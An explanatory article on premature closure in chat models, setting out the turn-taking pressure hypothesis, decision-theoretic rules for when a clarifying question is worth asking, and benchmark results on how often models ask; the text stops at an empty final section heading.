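# Turn-taking pressure and premature closure in language models: why chat models answer when they could ask

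## What premature closure is and how a chat model comes to take its turn

A chat model is a language model that takes turns with a person, replying to each message the person types. Some messages are ambiguous. In "Who is the highest paid football player?", "football" could mean soccer, as it does in most countries, or American football, as it does in the United States. The model can guess which sport the person meant and name a player, or it can ask first. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) includes the replies that three models gave to this question in May 2024. None of the models asked which sport the person meant. GPT-4 named the soccer players Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, Claude 3 Sonnet named the soccer player Kylian Mbappé, and Gemini named Joe Burrow, an American football quarterback.

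Premature closure is committing to an answer before there is enough information to support it. The model could instead ask the user a clarifying question before answering, to learn what the user meant or to get a missing fact. One explanation for premature closure is turn-taking pressure, the hypothesis that a model answers too early because the dialogue format gives it a turn and its training has taught it to fill a turn with an answer.

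### A term from medicine

Premature closure was a term for doctors' errors long before anyone applied it to software. In *Premature conclusions in diagnostic reasoning*, Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini (1985) gave physicians, residents and medical students three written cases and asked them to list all of each patient's problems. Premature closure occurred often, and about equally often at every level of training. In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005) reviewed 100 diagnostic errors and found that lack of knowledge was an uncommon cause. The most common was premature closure, which they defined as no longer considering reasonable alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis.

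Other medical authors define premature closure a little differently. The scoping review *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* (2025) describes it as accepting a diagnosis without sufficient information, and Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, as ending the encounter before gathering the critical data. These definitions apply only when there is more to find out, whereas a doctor who has every test result can still commit the error in Graber's sense.

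Research on language models adopted the second sense. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) defines the error as "inappropriate commitment under uncertainty", which covers any case where a model answers when asking, abstaining, escalating or refusing would have been safer. Another medical evaluation, *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), lists premature closure among the models' most frequent types of reasoning error. The same behaviour has other names outside medicine. For example, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and colleagues, 2025) refers to "premature answer attempts".

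Medical researchers also disagree about whether premature closure explains anything. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) had 58 medical students diagnose 12 written cases, some of which opened with a striking but misleading detail. With the detail at the start, the mean accuracy score fell from 0.27 to 0.11 out of 1, and the students read faster, at 0.44 seconds a word instead of 0.49. The experimenters had told them to work quickly and trust first impressions, which may have enlarged the effect. Al Essa and colleagues conclude that premature closure is a consequence of confidence in an early hypothesis and should not count as a bias in its own right. The same caution seems right for language models, because calling a reply premature describes what the model did without explaining why.

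### Three things it is easily confused with

A wrong answer to a clear question is a different failure from premature closure. If a model gives the wrong year for the end of a war, asking the user a question would not have helped, because the user left nothing out. A premature answer can also be right by luck, as Gemini's reply about Joe Burrow was for anyone who meant American football.

Refusing and asking a clarifying question both leave the user without an immediate answer, but only the question lets the user get one by adding information. Handler and colleagues count both among the safer alternatives. That is reasonable in medicine, where acting on a guess can injure someone, but refusing to discuss football salaries would help nobody.

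A model can commit to an answer even when its wording is cautious. Handler and colleagues saw two models warn of the danger in a probable case of appendicitis and still go along with the request to send the child home. Conversely, a reply that flatly names Ronaldo for soccer and Burrow for American football commits to neither reading. A reply that states its assumption falls somewhere in between. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents (models that search and write reports on their own), sorts replies to incomplete queries into those that ask, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no sign of noticing a gap. A model that states its assumption is still guessing, but the user can see the guess and correct it.

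### Ambiguous and underspecified requests

The football question is an ambiguous request, meaning that it has two or more readings with different right answers. "Book a reasonable flight" is an underspecified request, one that leaves out information a good answer depends on. The wording is clear, but the budget is missing. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for making test tasks by deleting information from complete ones, gives the flight example and draws a similar distinction. A model can answer an ambiguous question under each reading in a single reply if there are few readings, but it can't find out the traveller's budget by covering the possibilities. The user may not volunteer the missing fact either, because, as *QuestBench* (2025) points out, users may not know what the model lacks.

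The term "underspecified" has no settled definition. The taxonomy in *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) treats ambiguous words and references as kinds of underspecification, so figures for "underspecified" queries from different papers may measure different things.

A request can also omit something without being underspecified in a way that matters. Pu and colleagues made 233 shortened versions of office tasks and had agents attempt each one several times. The agents always failed on 146, had mixed results on 54, and reliably inferred the missing piece and succeeded on 15. The remaining 18 had become different but complete tasks. The researchers also noticed that a vague phrase such as "the file" could do more harm than an outright deletion. Agents often made a confident wrong assumption about the vague phrase, while a gap may have been easier to recognise.

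### How a chat model is made

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the time. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the making of an open family of models from start to finish. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it reports about 47 days for pretraining and its follow-up stages, and about 9 days for everything afterwards.

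At this point, a model continues text but does not converse. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a pretrained Llama model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3, which had been through the later stages of training, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped.

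Supervised fine-tuning, the next stage, trains the model to imitate example replies token by token, and teaches it what a turn is. In the training examples, special markers open and close each message from the user or the assistant, and a turn is the text between them. When a user presses send, the software adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model generates text until it produces the marker that closes it. That text can be a clarifying question, but what the model usually writes depends on the replies in its training examples.

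Preference optimization then trains the model toward replies that raters, human or machine, preferred over alternatives. In the older version of the method, developers first train a reward model on the raters' choices, to score replies in the raters' place, and then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A cheaper version, direct preference optimization, does without the separate reward model. For a conversation so far *h*, a preferred reply *a* and a rejected reply *b*, training raises the quantity

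log σ( β log [π(a | h) / π₀(a | h)] − β log [π(b | h) / π₀(b | h)] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, π₀ is the probability under the model it started from, β is a constant that sets how strongly the comparison counts, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words, the preferred reply should gain probability relative to the rejected one. The formula contains the conversation up to the reply and the two replies, and nothing that came later. If a question would have led to a much better answer one turn on, that fact can enter only through the rater's choice of *a* over *b*.

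The last stage is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model attempts problems in mathematics, programming and similar fields, a program checks the results, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The textbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning reshapes attempts the model already makes and cannot reinforce one that never occurs. So if a model never asks questions after fine-tuning, rewarding questions later will not teach it to ask, however large the reward.

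### The hypothesis and its rivals

Turn-taking pressure is often presented as a single idea, but it is really a chain of four claims:

1. Human conversational norms shape the training text. People mostly respond to a question by answering it, and the examples that models imitate carry the same habit.
2. The dialogue format demands a reply. The model gets a turn after every message and has to put something in it, even when the user has given it too little to go on.
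3. Raters judge that reply alone. Under single-turn rating they do not see how the conversation would have continued, so a finished answer looks better than a question whose benefit comes later.
4. Training amplifies the raters' choices, turning a mild preference for answers into a strong tendency to give them.

The third and fourth claims come closest to being attributable to specific sources. Zhang and colleagues suggest, explicitly as speculation, that annotators who see only one turn favour answers that are complete but presumptuous. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) reports that models gave a numerical answer to unanswerable questions in more than half of cases. It calls RLHF a plausible cause, but the high rate of answering does not by itself show which stage of training produced it.

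Researchers can test each link separately, and any one could fail while the others hold. To test the effect of the format, they can give one model the same request with and without the turn markers. To test the raters' preferences, they can offer them a choice between a good question and a presumptuous answer. To test amplification, they can compare versions of a model saved before and after preference optimization. This is possible with Olmo 3 because its release includes the intermediate checkpoints.

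Training practice complicates the third link. Ettinger and colleagues included multi-turn conversations in the preference data for one of their models, so single-turn rating is not universal. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers often skip preference tuning for agents. If those agents guess as much as chat models do, raters cannot be the whole explanation. However, a program that scores only finished work could create similar pressure, because a question contains nothing for it to check.

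One rival explanation is that models cannot tell what is missing, so they would fail to ask even without any pressure to answer. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) found that models were more likely to stop asking too early when a task lacked more facts. This is consistent with the rival explanation, but a constant pressure to answer would produce the same pattern. If a model has a 20% chance of answering instead of asking at each step, whatever it knows, it will stop early in 20% of tasks that lack one fact and in 49% of tasks that lack three.

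Su and Cardie (2026) provide evidence against this rival explanation in *Knowing but Not Showing*. They asked models to judge whether questions were ambiguous and, separately, to answer the same questions. The models could recognise ambiguity but rarely asked about it. However, recognising that something is missing is easier than knowing what to ask. In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tested how well models take a patient's history, some models asked several questions but still scored poorly.

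The other main rival explanation is that users often want an immediate answer, in which case much of the behaviour is not an error. Zhang and colleagues partly accept this, since their method prefers a direct answer when it would satisfy as many users as a clarifying question. Pu and colleagues list interruption, delay and some loss of trust as the drawbacks of questioning people who have delegated a long task, and hold that an agent should ask only when the expected value of the information outweighs them. If a model guesses wrong about football, the user has to send one more message.

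This second rival explanation is hard to separate from the hypothesis, since raters may favour direct answers simply because users do. A study in which raters choose the answer over the question therefore fits both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would have to show the same raters how each conversation turned out and check whether they still chose the answer.

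## When a clarifying question is worth asking

An answer is premature if, given what the model knew at the time, a clarifying question would have been worth more to the user than the model's best guess. A model that guesses which sport "football" means has not necessarily made a mistake, because the guess may be very likely to be right, or a question may be more trouble to the user than it is worth.

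### The decision rule

Let a right answer be worth 1 to the user and a wrong answer 0. If the likeliest reading of the request has probability *p*, and the model knows the facts, then answering at once is worth *p* on average. If the model asks first, let *a* be the probability that the exchange ends in a right answer, and let *c* be what the question costs the user in time and effort, on the same scale. Asking is then worth *a* − *c*, so the model should ask when

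*a* − *c* > *p*

Suppose *a* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.1, which makes asking worth 0.8. If the model assigns a 60% probability to the user meaning soccer and 40% to American football, answering is worth 0.6, so the model should ask. If the probabilities are 95% and 5%, answering is worth 0.95, so the model should answer. The two options are worth the same when *p* = 0.8.

With a 60/40 split between the two sports, a model that always guesses soccer will satisfy six users in ten, but all its answers are premature, and it scores 0.2 less per request than it would by asking. Decision theorists call this shortfall regret, and some benchmarks measure it. With a 95/5 split, guessing soccer is not premature, even for the one user in twenty who meant the other sport. Counting wrong answers is therefore a poor way to measure premature closure.

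The value of *a* depends partly on *p*, because a model that gets no useful reply can still fall back on its best guess. If the reply settles the matter with probability *r*, then *a* = *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*, and the rule simplifies to

*r*(1 − *p*) > *c*

A question is worth asking when the chance that the reply helps, times the chance that the guess would have been wrong, exceeds the burden of asking. If the reply helps with probability *r* = 0.75, asking raises the chance of a right answer by 0.3 when the split is 60/40, but by less than 0.04 when it is 95/5.

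In practice *r* can be much lower. *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), a benchmark for search assistants, used a language model to play the user and answer the tested model's questions. In 60% to 70% of 518 cases, depending on the model asking, a single question drew no usable information. The simulated user could reply only from a fixed description of what the user wanted, and a real person might have had more to offer. But some of the questions were poor, such as asking for a city when location was irrelevant to the request. If *r* is only one third, a question at 60/40 gains 0.13, which is barely enough to justify asking.

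Long before chat models, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment, then did nothing, asked, or went ahead, whichever had the highest expected value. This produced two probability thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower one, asked between the two, and acted above the upper one. The thresholds varied with the circumstances. For example, an unwanted action did more harm when the user was concentrating on something else, so LookOut required a higher probability before acting. A chat model cannot stay silent, so only the upper threshold, between asking and answering, applies to it.

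### Answering without settling the matter

A model can also answer under both readings. Suppose both answers are correct and having to read the unwanted one reduces the reply's value by 0.1, as much as a question would. The reply is then worth 0.9. At 60/40 odds, this is better than asking (0.8) or guessing (0.6), but at 95/5, guessing is still better. The advantage of answering every reading disappears as the number of readings grows. With five, the four unwanted answers subtract 0.4, so the reply is worth 0.6.

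The model can also guess soccer and state its assumption. If correcting a wrong guess subtracts 0.1 from the value to the user and leads to a right answer with probability 0.9, answering first is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.92. Asking first, with the same chance to correct a failed answer afterwards, is worth 0.88. Answering first is better here because only users for whom the model guessed wrong spend time on a correction, while every user would spend time on a question. If a correction subtracts 0.3, perhaps because the user has to read a long report before spotting the mistake, asking first is better, at 0.86 to 0.84.

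Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that makes this comparison. It lists what the user might mean, weights each possibility by plausibility, simulates the user's reaction to a question and to an answer, and picks the option with the higher net value. They tested it on ambiguous factual questions with a simulated user, once with the assistant's first answer as final and once with corrections allowed. With a small Llama model, their assistant needed fewer clarifications (questions and corrections combined) when corrections were allowed than when the first answer was final, while every other method needed more. Extra reasoning did not lead ordinary models to the same behaviour. With its reasoning effort set above low, GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications, and its answers did not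 steadily improve.

Evidence from research agents looks less favourable to stated assumptions. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* tested agents on research questions with details removed, then scored their reports against the original, complete questions. In three of four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness of a gap. The researchers suggest that agents may have noticed gaps mainly when they were serious, which would mean those requests were already harder. The scoring also left out the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can object to it.

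However, the same experiment gives a reason not to rely on corrections when the output is long. The agents' citations supported their claims about as well as before, even when the report addressed the wrong question, so a user may take a while to notice that a well-sourced report covers the wrong population or period.

### The value of information

Some clarifying questions are much better than others. Decision theorists compare them by their value of information, which is how much better someone can expect to do by learning the answer first than by acting now. In *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, Rao and Daumé (2018) ranked questions on technical help forums by a version of this measure called the expected value of perfect information.

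In their example, someone asks for help with a setting on the Ubuntu operating system without giving the version. A helper could ask for the version, which the user probably knows and which affects the solution. Asking for the make of the wifi card would get an answer of no use. Asking whether the user has one exact combination of version, kernel and processor is too specific, because "no" would leave the helper almost where they started. The value of a question *q* about a post *x* is

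value(*q*) = Σⱼ P(*y*ⱼ | *x*, *q*) × U(*x* + *y*ⱼ)

where each *y*ⱼ is a possible reply, P is the probability of getting it, and U measures how useful the post would be with that reply added.

Rao and Daumé estimated P and U with neural networks, using 77,097 posts from three forums, each paired with a question someone had asked and the poster's reply. For a new post, their system finds the ten most similar posts and uses their questions as candidates and their replies as possible answers. Ten experts then judged the candidates for 500 posts, two experts to a post. For 27.7% of posts, the system's top choice was a question that at least one expert had picked as the best, compared with 17.5% for a random choice and 25.2% for a network that had the same inputs but did not sum over possible replies. When the researchers excluded the question that had actually been asked, the neural systems no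 longer differed significantly. The experts seldom agreed on a single best question, though they usually accepted each other's choice as valid.

The formula ranks questions. To decide whether to ask one, the model must also subtract the value of acting now and the penalty for asking. In the football case, a reply that settles the intended meaning guarantees a right answer, so perfect information is worth 1 − *p*, which is 0.4 at 60/40 and 0.05 at 95/5. If the penalty for asking is 0.1, no question is worth asking at 95/5, however well the model words it.

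Higher stakes change this. If a wrong answer does harm of size *L* instead of merely being worth nothing, the rule becomes

*r*(1 − *p*)(1 + *L*) > *c*

With *r* = 0.75 and *L* = 2, asking a question gains 0.11 even at 95/5, so it is still worth asking. A model that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed threshold will therefore ask too little about medicine or too much about football.

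*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested when to ask with a guessing game in which naming an animal correctly earned 1 point, diagnosing a disease correctly earned 10, and each question carried a penalty. It compared confidence thresholds and fixed numbers of questions with its own method, which asks only when the estimated gain exceeds the penalty. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best confidence threshold fell from 0.9 to 0.5 as the penalty per question rose from 0.01 to 0.10, so a threshold tuned for one penalty was wrong for another. The paper's method beat the best tuned alternative at penalties up to 0.05, where it scored 5.01 against 3.65. At 0.10 it did worse than the best alternative, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, below the 0 it would have scored by never asking. It evidently overestimated the gain from questions with high penalties, possibly because its estimates rely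 on the model's own probabilities, which were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

A question can also reduce uncertainty without improving the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their assistant with two others on ambiguous factual questions. One chose questions by how much uncertainty they would remove, and the other kept asking until its uncertainty fell far enough. With GPT-5.4-mini, both gave answers of similar quality to their assistant's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a simulated kitchen, where the assistant had to learn preferences such as non-dairy milk, theirs satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences after seeing examples of other users. A model fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

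The rule applies again after each reply, and later questions tend to improve the result less. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had to ask a set number of questions before turning a user's request into a database query. Accuracy rose from 64.9% with two questions to 88.9% with ten, an average of 3 percentage points per additional question. The extra eight are therefore worth asking only if the average burden of each on the user is less than 3% of the value of a correct query.

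### The conversation as a process with a hidden goal

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues extended this kind of reasoning to whole conversations in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024). In their model, the user has a goal that the chatbot cannot observe, and the opening request reveals only part of it. The chatbot and user take turns replying until the user stops. The conversation's value depends on the hidden goal. This set-up is called a partially observable decision process. A policy is a rule that determines the chatbot's next reply from the conversation so far, and the best policy is the one whose conversations have the highest average value.

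They sort replies mainly into five strategies:

| Strategy | What the reply does | Reply to "Is my outfit appropriate for the event?" |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Declines to answer | States that an AI model cannot answer |
| Respond | Answers directly, with no questions or alternatives | "Yes, it is!" |
| Hedge | Gives many answers that depend on the missing facts | Goes through dress code, fabric, colours and so on |
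| Clarify | Asks up to three questions | Asks what the user is wearing and what the dress code is |
| Interrogate | Asks more than three questions | Asks about height, trousers, favourite colour and more |

Hedging corresponds to covering several readings. The scheme has no separate category for a direct answer that states its assumption.

Herlihy and colleagues had GPT-4 label a random sample of 600 English requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. It marked more than 23% as severely underspecified, meaning that a good answer would be difficult without the missing facts. In one of these, a friend barely talked to the user anymore, and the user did not know why.

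This figure is very rough. On artificial requests with known labels, the classifier caught only 14% of the severely underspecified ones. At that rate, it would have flagged about 14% of the OpenAssistant sample even if every request in it were severely underspecified, yet it flagged 23%. It must have behaved differently on the real requests, so the artificial test is weak evidence of its accuracy on them.

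OpenAssistant is also an unusual source of requests. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,000 volunteers produced the collection for use in training, under guidelines that encouraged diverse and challenging prompts. Someone who invents a request for a dataset may have no real goal that a clarifying question could uncover.

In a newer estimate, from *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model labelled more than 75% of 500 requests as underspecified. The requests came from WildChat, a collection of people's real conversations with ChatGPT, and the definition was looser, covering any request that lacked the detail for a concrete answer. Neither estimate gives the share of requests on which a model should ask a question, since that also depends on how good the model's best guess is and how much a question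 would inconvenience the user.

### Why a single-reply rating gives a question no credit

Herlihy and colleagues contrast two objectives. Write *g* for the user's goal, *x* for the request, *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on for the model's replies, and *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on for what the user writes back. The objective for the whole conversation is to maximise

E[ U(*g*, *x*, *m*₁, *u*₁, *m*₂, *u*₂, …) ]

where U is the value to the user and E is the average over users. The objective they attribute to RLHF is to maximise

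E_raters[ U(*g*, *x*, *m*₁) ]

which ends after one reply and averages over the requests and goals that raters have in mind. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes training of this kind. The software presented a prompt, the model produced one response, the reward model scored it, and the episode ended.

At 60/40, the guess is worth 0.6 over the whole conversation and the question 0.8. Under the single-reply objective, the guess is still worth 0.6, because the first reply contains the whole answer. The question scores 0 because it contains no answer, or −0.1 if the rater counts the user's effort. It would probably lead to the right answer in *m*₂, but the objective leaves *m*₂ out. The guess still scores higher under this objective when the request is more ambiguous. With ten equally likely readings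 and *a* still at 0.9, a guess is worth 0.1 and a question 0.8 over the whole conversation, but their single-reply scores are 0.1 and 0.

This calculation assumes that the rater scores a reply only on what it provides immediately. A rater who considered what the question would lead to could give it the full 0.8.

Raters also have to guess the user's goal. A rater who thinks only of soccer will see no ambiguity in the football question and will consider a request for clarification a waste of time. The InstructGPT paper acknowledges that its labelers were not the users who wrote the prompts and could have misread what those users wanted. OpenAI asked the labelers to infer the user's intent and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Skipping those prompts would have removed some of the cases where a clarifying question was most useful.

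### What the experiments tested

Herlihy and colleagues first tested what GPT-4 does by default. The model answered directly far more often than anything else, on both OpenAssistant and artificial requests, however much information was missing. It hedged and asked clarifying questions somewhat more often as requests became vaguer.

They then used film recommendations to test whether asking would have worked better. Each simulated user had up to four requirements, for genre, release date, audience and running time, but included only some of them in the opening request. A recommendation ended the conversation and was scored by the average share of requirements that the recommended films met. If GPT-4 asked a question instead, the simulated user revealed a requirement only when asked for it. Conversations that opened with a few questions scored nothing on the first turn but ended with better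 recommendations, especially when the opening request had included at most one requirement.

The test favoured questions in some respects. The simulated user always cooperated and never left, and the score did not penalize asking. The researchers measured burden separately, by the length of the reply, and clarifying questions were the shortest on average, but that measure leaves out the user's effort in answering them. The scoring also put hedging at a disadvantage, because it averaged over every film on a list, whereas a real user could pick the one that suited them. On the other hand, the simulated user could not elaborate on a requirement it had already revealed, as a person often could, so the benefit of asking may be larger than the test suggests.

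When the researchers told GPT-4 to ask about important missing factors and otherwise answer directly, its recommendations improved on the vaguest requests, though it often asked more than three questions about them. Its recommendations on complete requests stayed about as good. Telling it only to consider whether it had enough information made little difference to how often it asked. The researchers also built a system that looked up the five most similar past requests and chose the strategy that had worked best for them. This system did slightly better than the first instruction.

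None of these experiments tested the cause. Herlihy and colleagues first conjecture that single-reply ratings play a role, but their conclusion treats this as an explanation. They did not study raters and had access only to the finished GPT-4, so their results cannot show which stage of training produced its tendency to answer directly.

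## How often models ask when a request is ambiguous

Current models almost never ask about an ambiguous request in some tests, and ask nearly nine times in ten in others. Much of the difference comes from the instructions. Models mostly answer when the prompt leaves the choice to them, and ask far more often when they are explicitly told to choose between asking and answering. The tests also differ in which requests they count as ambiguous, who replies to the model's questions, and whether asking earns any credit.

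### From search engines to AmbigQA

The first large tests came from research on search engines. Two people who search for "dinosaur" may want different things. *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues, 2019) took 198 topics like this and split them into 762 specific needs. Crowd workers wrote clarifying questions for each topic, then answered them once for every need, producing a bank of more than 10,000 questions with answers called Qulac (short for "questions for lack of clarity"). A system under test picks a question from the bank, receives the stored answer and searches again. When the researchers always picked the question that turned out to work best, the share of searches with a relevant first result more than doubled. This is an upper limit on the gain from one question, because a real system can't know in advance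 which question will work best.

Most of Qulac's topics were unclear, so it was poorly suited to detecting systems that ask too many questions. Its successor ClariQ, the dataset for the public challenge described in *ConvAI3* (2020), added topics that needed no clarification, as *Evaluating Mixed-initiative Conversational Search Systems via User Simulation* (2022) explains. *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions* (2021) reports that automatic scores agreed with a human-in-the-loop evaluation.

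*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) started from 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. Annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each one. For "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?", they recorded both the London premiere on 4 November 2001 and the cinema release on 16 November. More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had at least two answers. In the training set, where only one annotator looked at each question, the share was 47%.

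The Harry Potter question is ambiguous only to someone who has read about the premiere. Nearly everyone who asks it presumably wants the cinema date, so a clarifying question isn't worth asking. Other items divide users more evenly. The answer to "How many sacks does clay matthews have in his career?" is 69.5 for Clay Matthews Jr. and 91.5 for Clay Matthews III, both American football players. People also found it hard to identify all the readings. When Min and colleagues compared the answers of two annotators working separately, the overlap was 61 on a scale from 0 to 100.

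AmbigQA required a system to list every answer, with the question rewritten to fit each one, so a clarifying question would have scored zero. Min and colleagues chose this format so that users would get a complete reply at once. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) later paired 5,653 ambiguous questions with clarifying questions, which InstructGPT drafted and people corrected.

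### Labelling a request as ambiguous

*CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) contains about 12,000 requests, some ambiguous and some clear. The ambiguous ones are of eight kinds, from phrases with two meanings ("Tell me about the source of Nile", where "source of Nile" is also the name of a board game) to missing personal details ("Suggest me some gifts for my mother"). In one task, the model classifies a single request as ambiguous or clear. In a second, it writes a clarifying question, which nobody answers. Software measures how similar the question is to a reference question, and human raters judge whether it would help.

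ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, correctly labelled 54% of requests as ambiguous or clear, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Smaller open models did no better than chance, mostly because they labelled clear requests as ambiguous too. Raters found about half of ChatGPT's clarifying questions helpful. When a request lacked a detail such as a date or a place, just over half of the unhelpful questions were about the wrong aspect of the request.

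ChatGPT did worst on requests whose examples pointed to two different rules. It labelled 38% of these correctly, and in 82% of its errors it called a contradictory request clear. Zhang, Qin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning and RLHF taught ChatGPT to respond to everything, but they did not test a version from before that training, so this is a guess. CLAMBER's accuracy scores don't measure how often models ask, because labelling requests is a different task from asking about them, as Su and Cardie's results showed.

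### Choosing between a question and an answer

In *ClarifyMT-Bench*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models ask or answer when a request is ambiguous. They collected 1,020 ambiguous requests, most of them written by language models, and continued each into six short dialogues, one for each of six types of user. In one example, the user wants a three-day trip and the assistant asks about destination, dates and budget. The precise user names Kyoto, the dates and $800, while the vague user replies, "Somewhere in Japan in early spring." Of the other four, one changes the subject, one gives contradictory answers, one gets a fact wrong, and one refuses to clarify: "Just make the plan for me. Anything is fine."

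These replies are all written before the test begins, so a model never gets an answer to its own questions. It reads the dialogue so far and must begin its reply with "The answer is" or "The clarifying question is". It earns a point for asking at the start and after any of the four unhelpful replies, and for answering once the user has been precise or has refused.

Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer prematurely, and more so as the dialogue goes on. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 78% on the first turn to 57% on the second and 56% on the third. The accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, fell from 87% to 51% and then to 21%.

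These numbers make the effect of depth look larger than it is. For all ten models, the second-turn figure is within one percentage point of the first-turn figure multiplied by the model's average accuracy across the six types of user. This would happen if a dialogue counted as correct on the second turn only when the model had also been correct on the first. Under that method, a model that chose correctly 80% of the time on every turn would score 80%, then 64%, then 51%.

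The results for each type of user are more informative. This table converts them into the percentage of the time that a model asked. The second column averages the results for the four unhelpful types.

| Model | Opening request (should ask) | After an unhelpful reply (should ask) | After a precise reply (should answer) | After a refusal (should answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75 | 94 | 63 | 64 |
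| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89 | 93 | 51 | 86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78 | 81 | 31 | 59 |
| o3 | 72 | 68 | 44 | 44 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87 | 45 | 3 | 27 |

Qwen 2.5 7B fits the paper's description. It asked once, then usually answered even if the reply was useless. But six of the ten models, including the first three in the table, asked more often after an unhelpful reply than they had at the start. Their main fault on the second turn was asking too often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked again in 63% of the dialogues where the user had just given a precise answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash asked again in 86% of those where the user had declined to say more.

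Some of those extra questions may have been reasonable. Luo and colleagues did not list which details each request required, and assumed that a precise reply supplied enough detail. A travel agent who knew the city, the dates and the budget might still ask how many people were going. The high rates in the first column are also partly due to the prompt, which includes asking as an option, with instructions on when to use it.

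### Conversations with a hidden intent

In RegretBench, which Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, introduced in July 2026, the model does get replies to its own questions. A typical request is "Who are the main actors in the film Red Dust?", a title that several films share. The software picks one film at random as the user's hidden intent. GPT-5 Nano plays the user, and the model may ask up to five questions before it answers. The conversation then earns a reward

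*R* = *U* − *C* − *P*

where *U* is 1 if the model settles on the right intent and 0 otherwise, *C* grows with the number of tokens the model writes, and *P* adds up penalties, for example for questions that do not help to tell the intents apart. Regret is the difference between this reward and that of a reference program, which has a list of the possible intents and of the details that separate them. Ta and colleagues divide regret by the amount the reference program gains over the best immediate answer. A normalised regret of 0 therefore means that the model clarified as well as the reference program, and 1 that it did no better than answering at once.

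| Model | Right intent | Questions per request | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 1.4 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (reasoning off) | 75% | 1.2 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 77% | 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| K2-V2 | 39% | 0.0 | 0.27 | 1.02 |
| K2 Think V2 | 74% | 4.1 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro performed best but missed more than half of what good questions could have added. K2-V2 almost never asked and was right 39% of the time. K2 Think V2 asked four questions per request but was right less often than GPT-4.1, which asked about one. GPT-4.1 has no reasoning mode, yet it earned almost the same reward as Gemini 3.1 Pro. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that extended reasoning does not reliably help with coding requests either, and that even advanced models asked poor questions about ambiguous requirements.

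Most models in RegretBench asked about one question per request, much more than the football example would suggest. One likely reason is that Ta and colleagues kept only requests with visibly ambiguous wording and dropped any with one dominant reading, such as "What is Neymar known for?" Another likely reason is that the instructions, in the paper's examples, have the model mark each reply as either ASK or ANSWER. RegretBench therefore tests how well models clarify when a question is plainly called for, and gives little idea of how often they would ask in ordinary use.

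Models did worse on a smaller set of 377 shopping requests, where the simulated user wanted one particular product. Llama 4 Maverick did best of the three models tested. It asked 2.4 questions per request, but its normalised regret of 0.99 was about the same as if it had recommended a product immediately. Grok 4.1 Fast asked 2.9 questions per request and had a normalised regret of 2.0, much worse than if it had recommended a product immediately.

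### What models do when the choice is theirs

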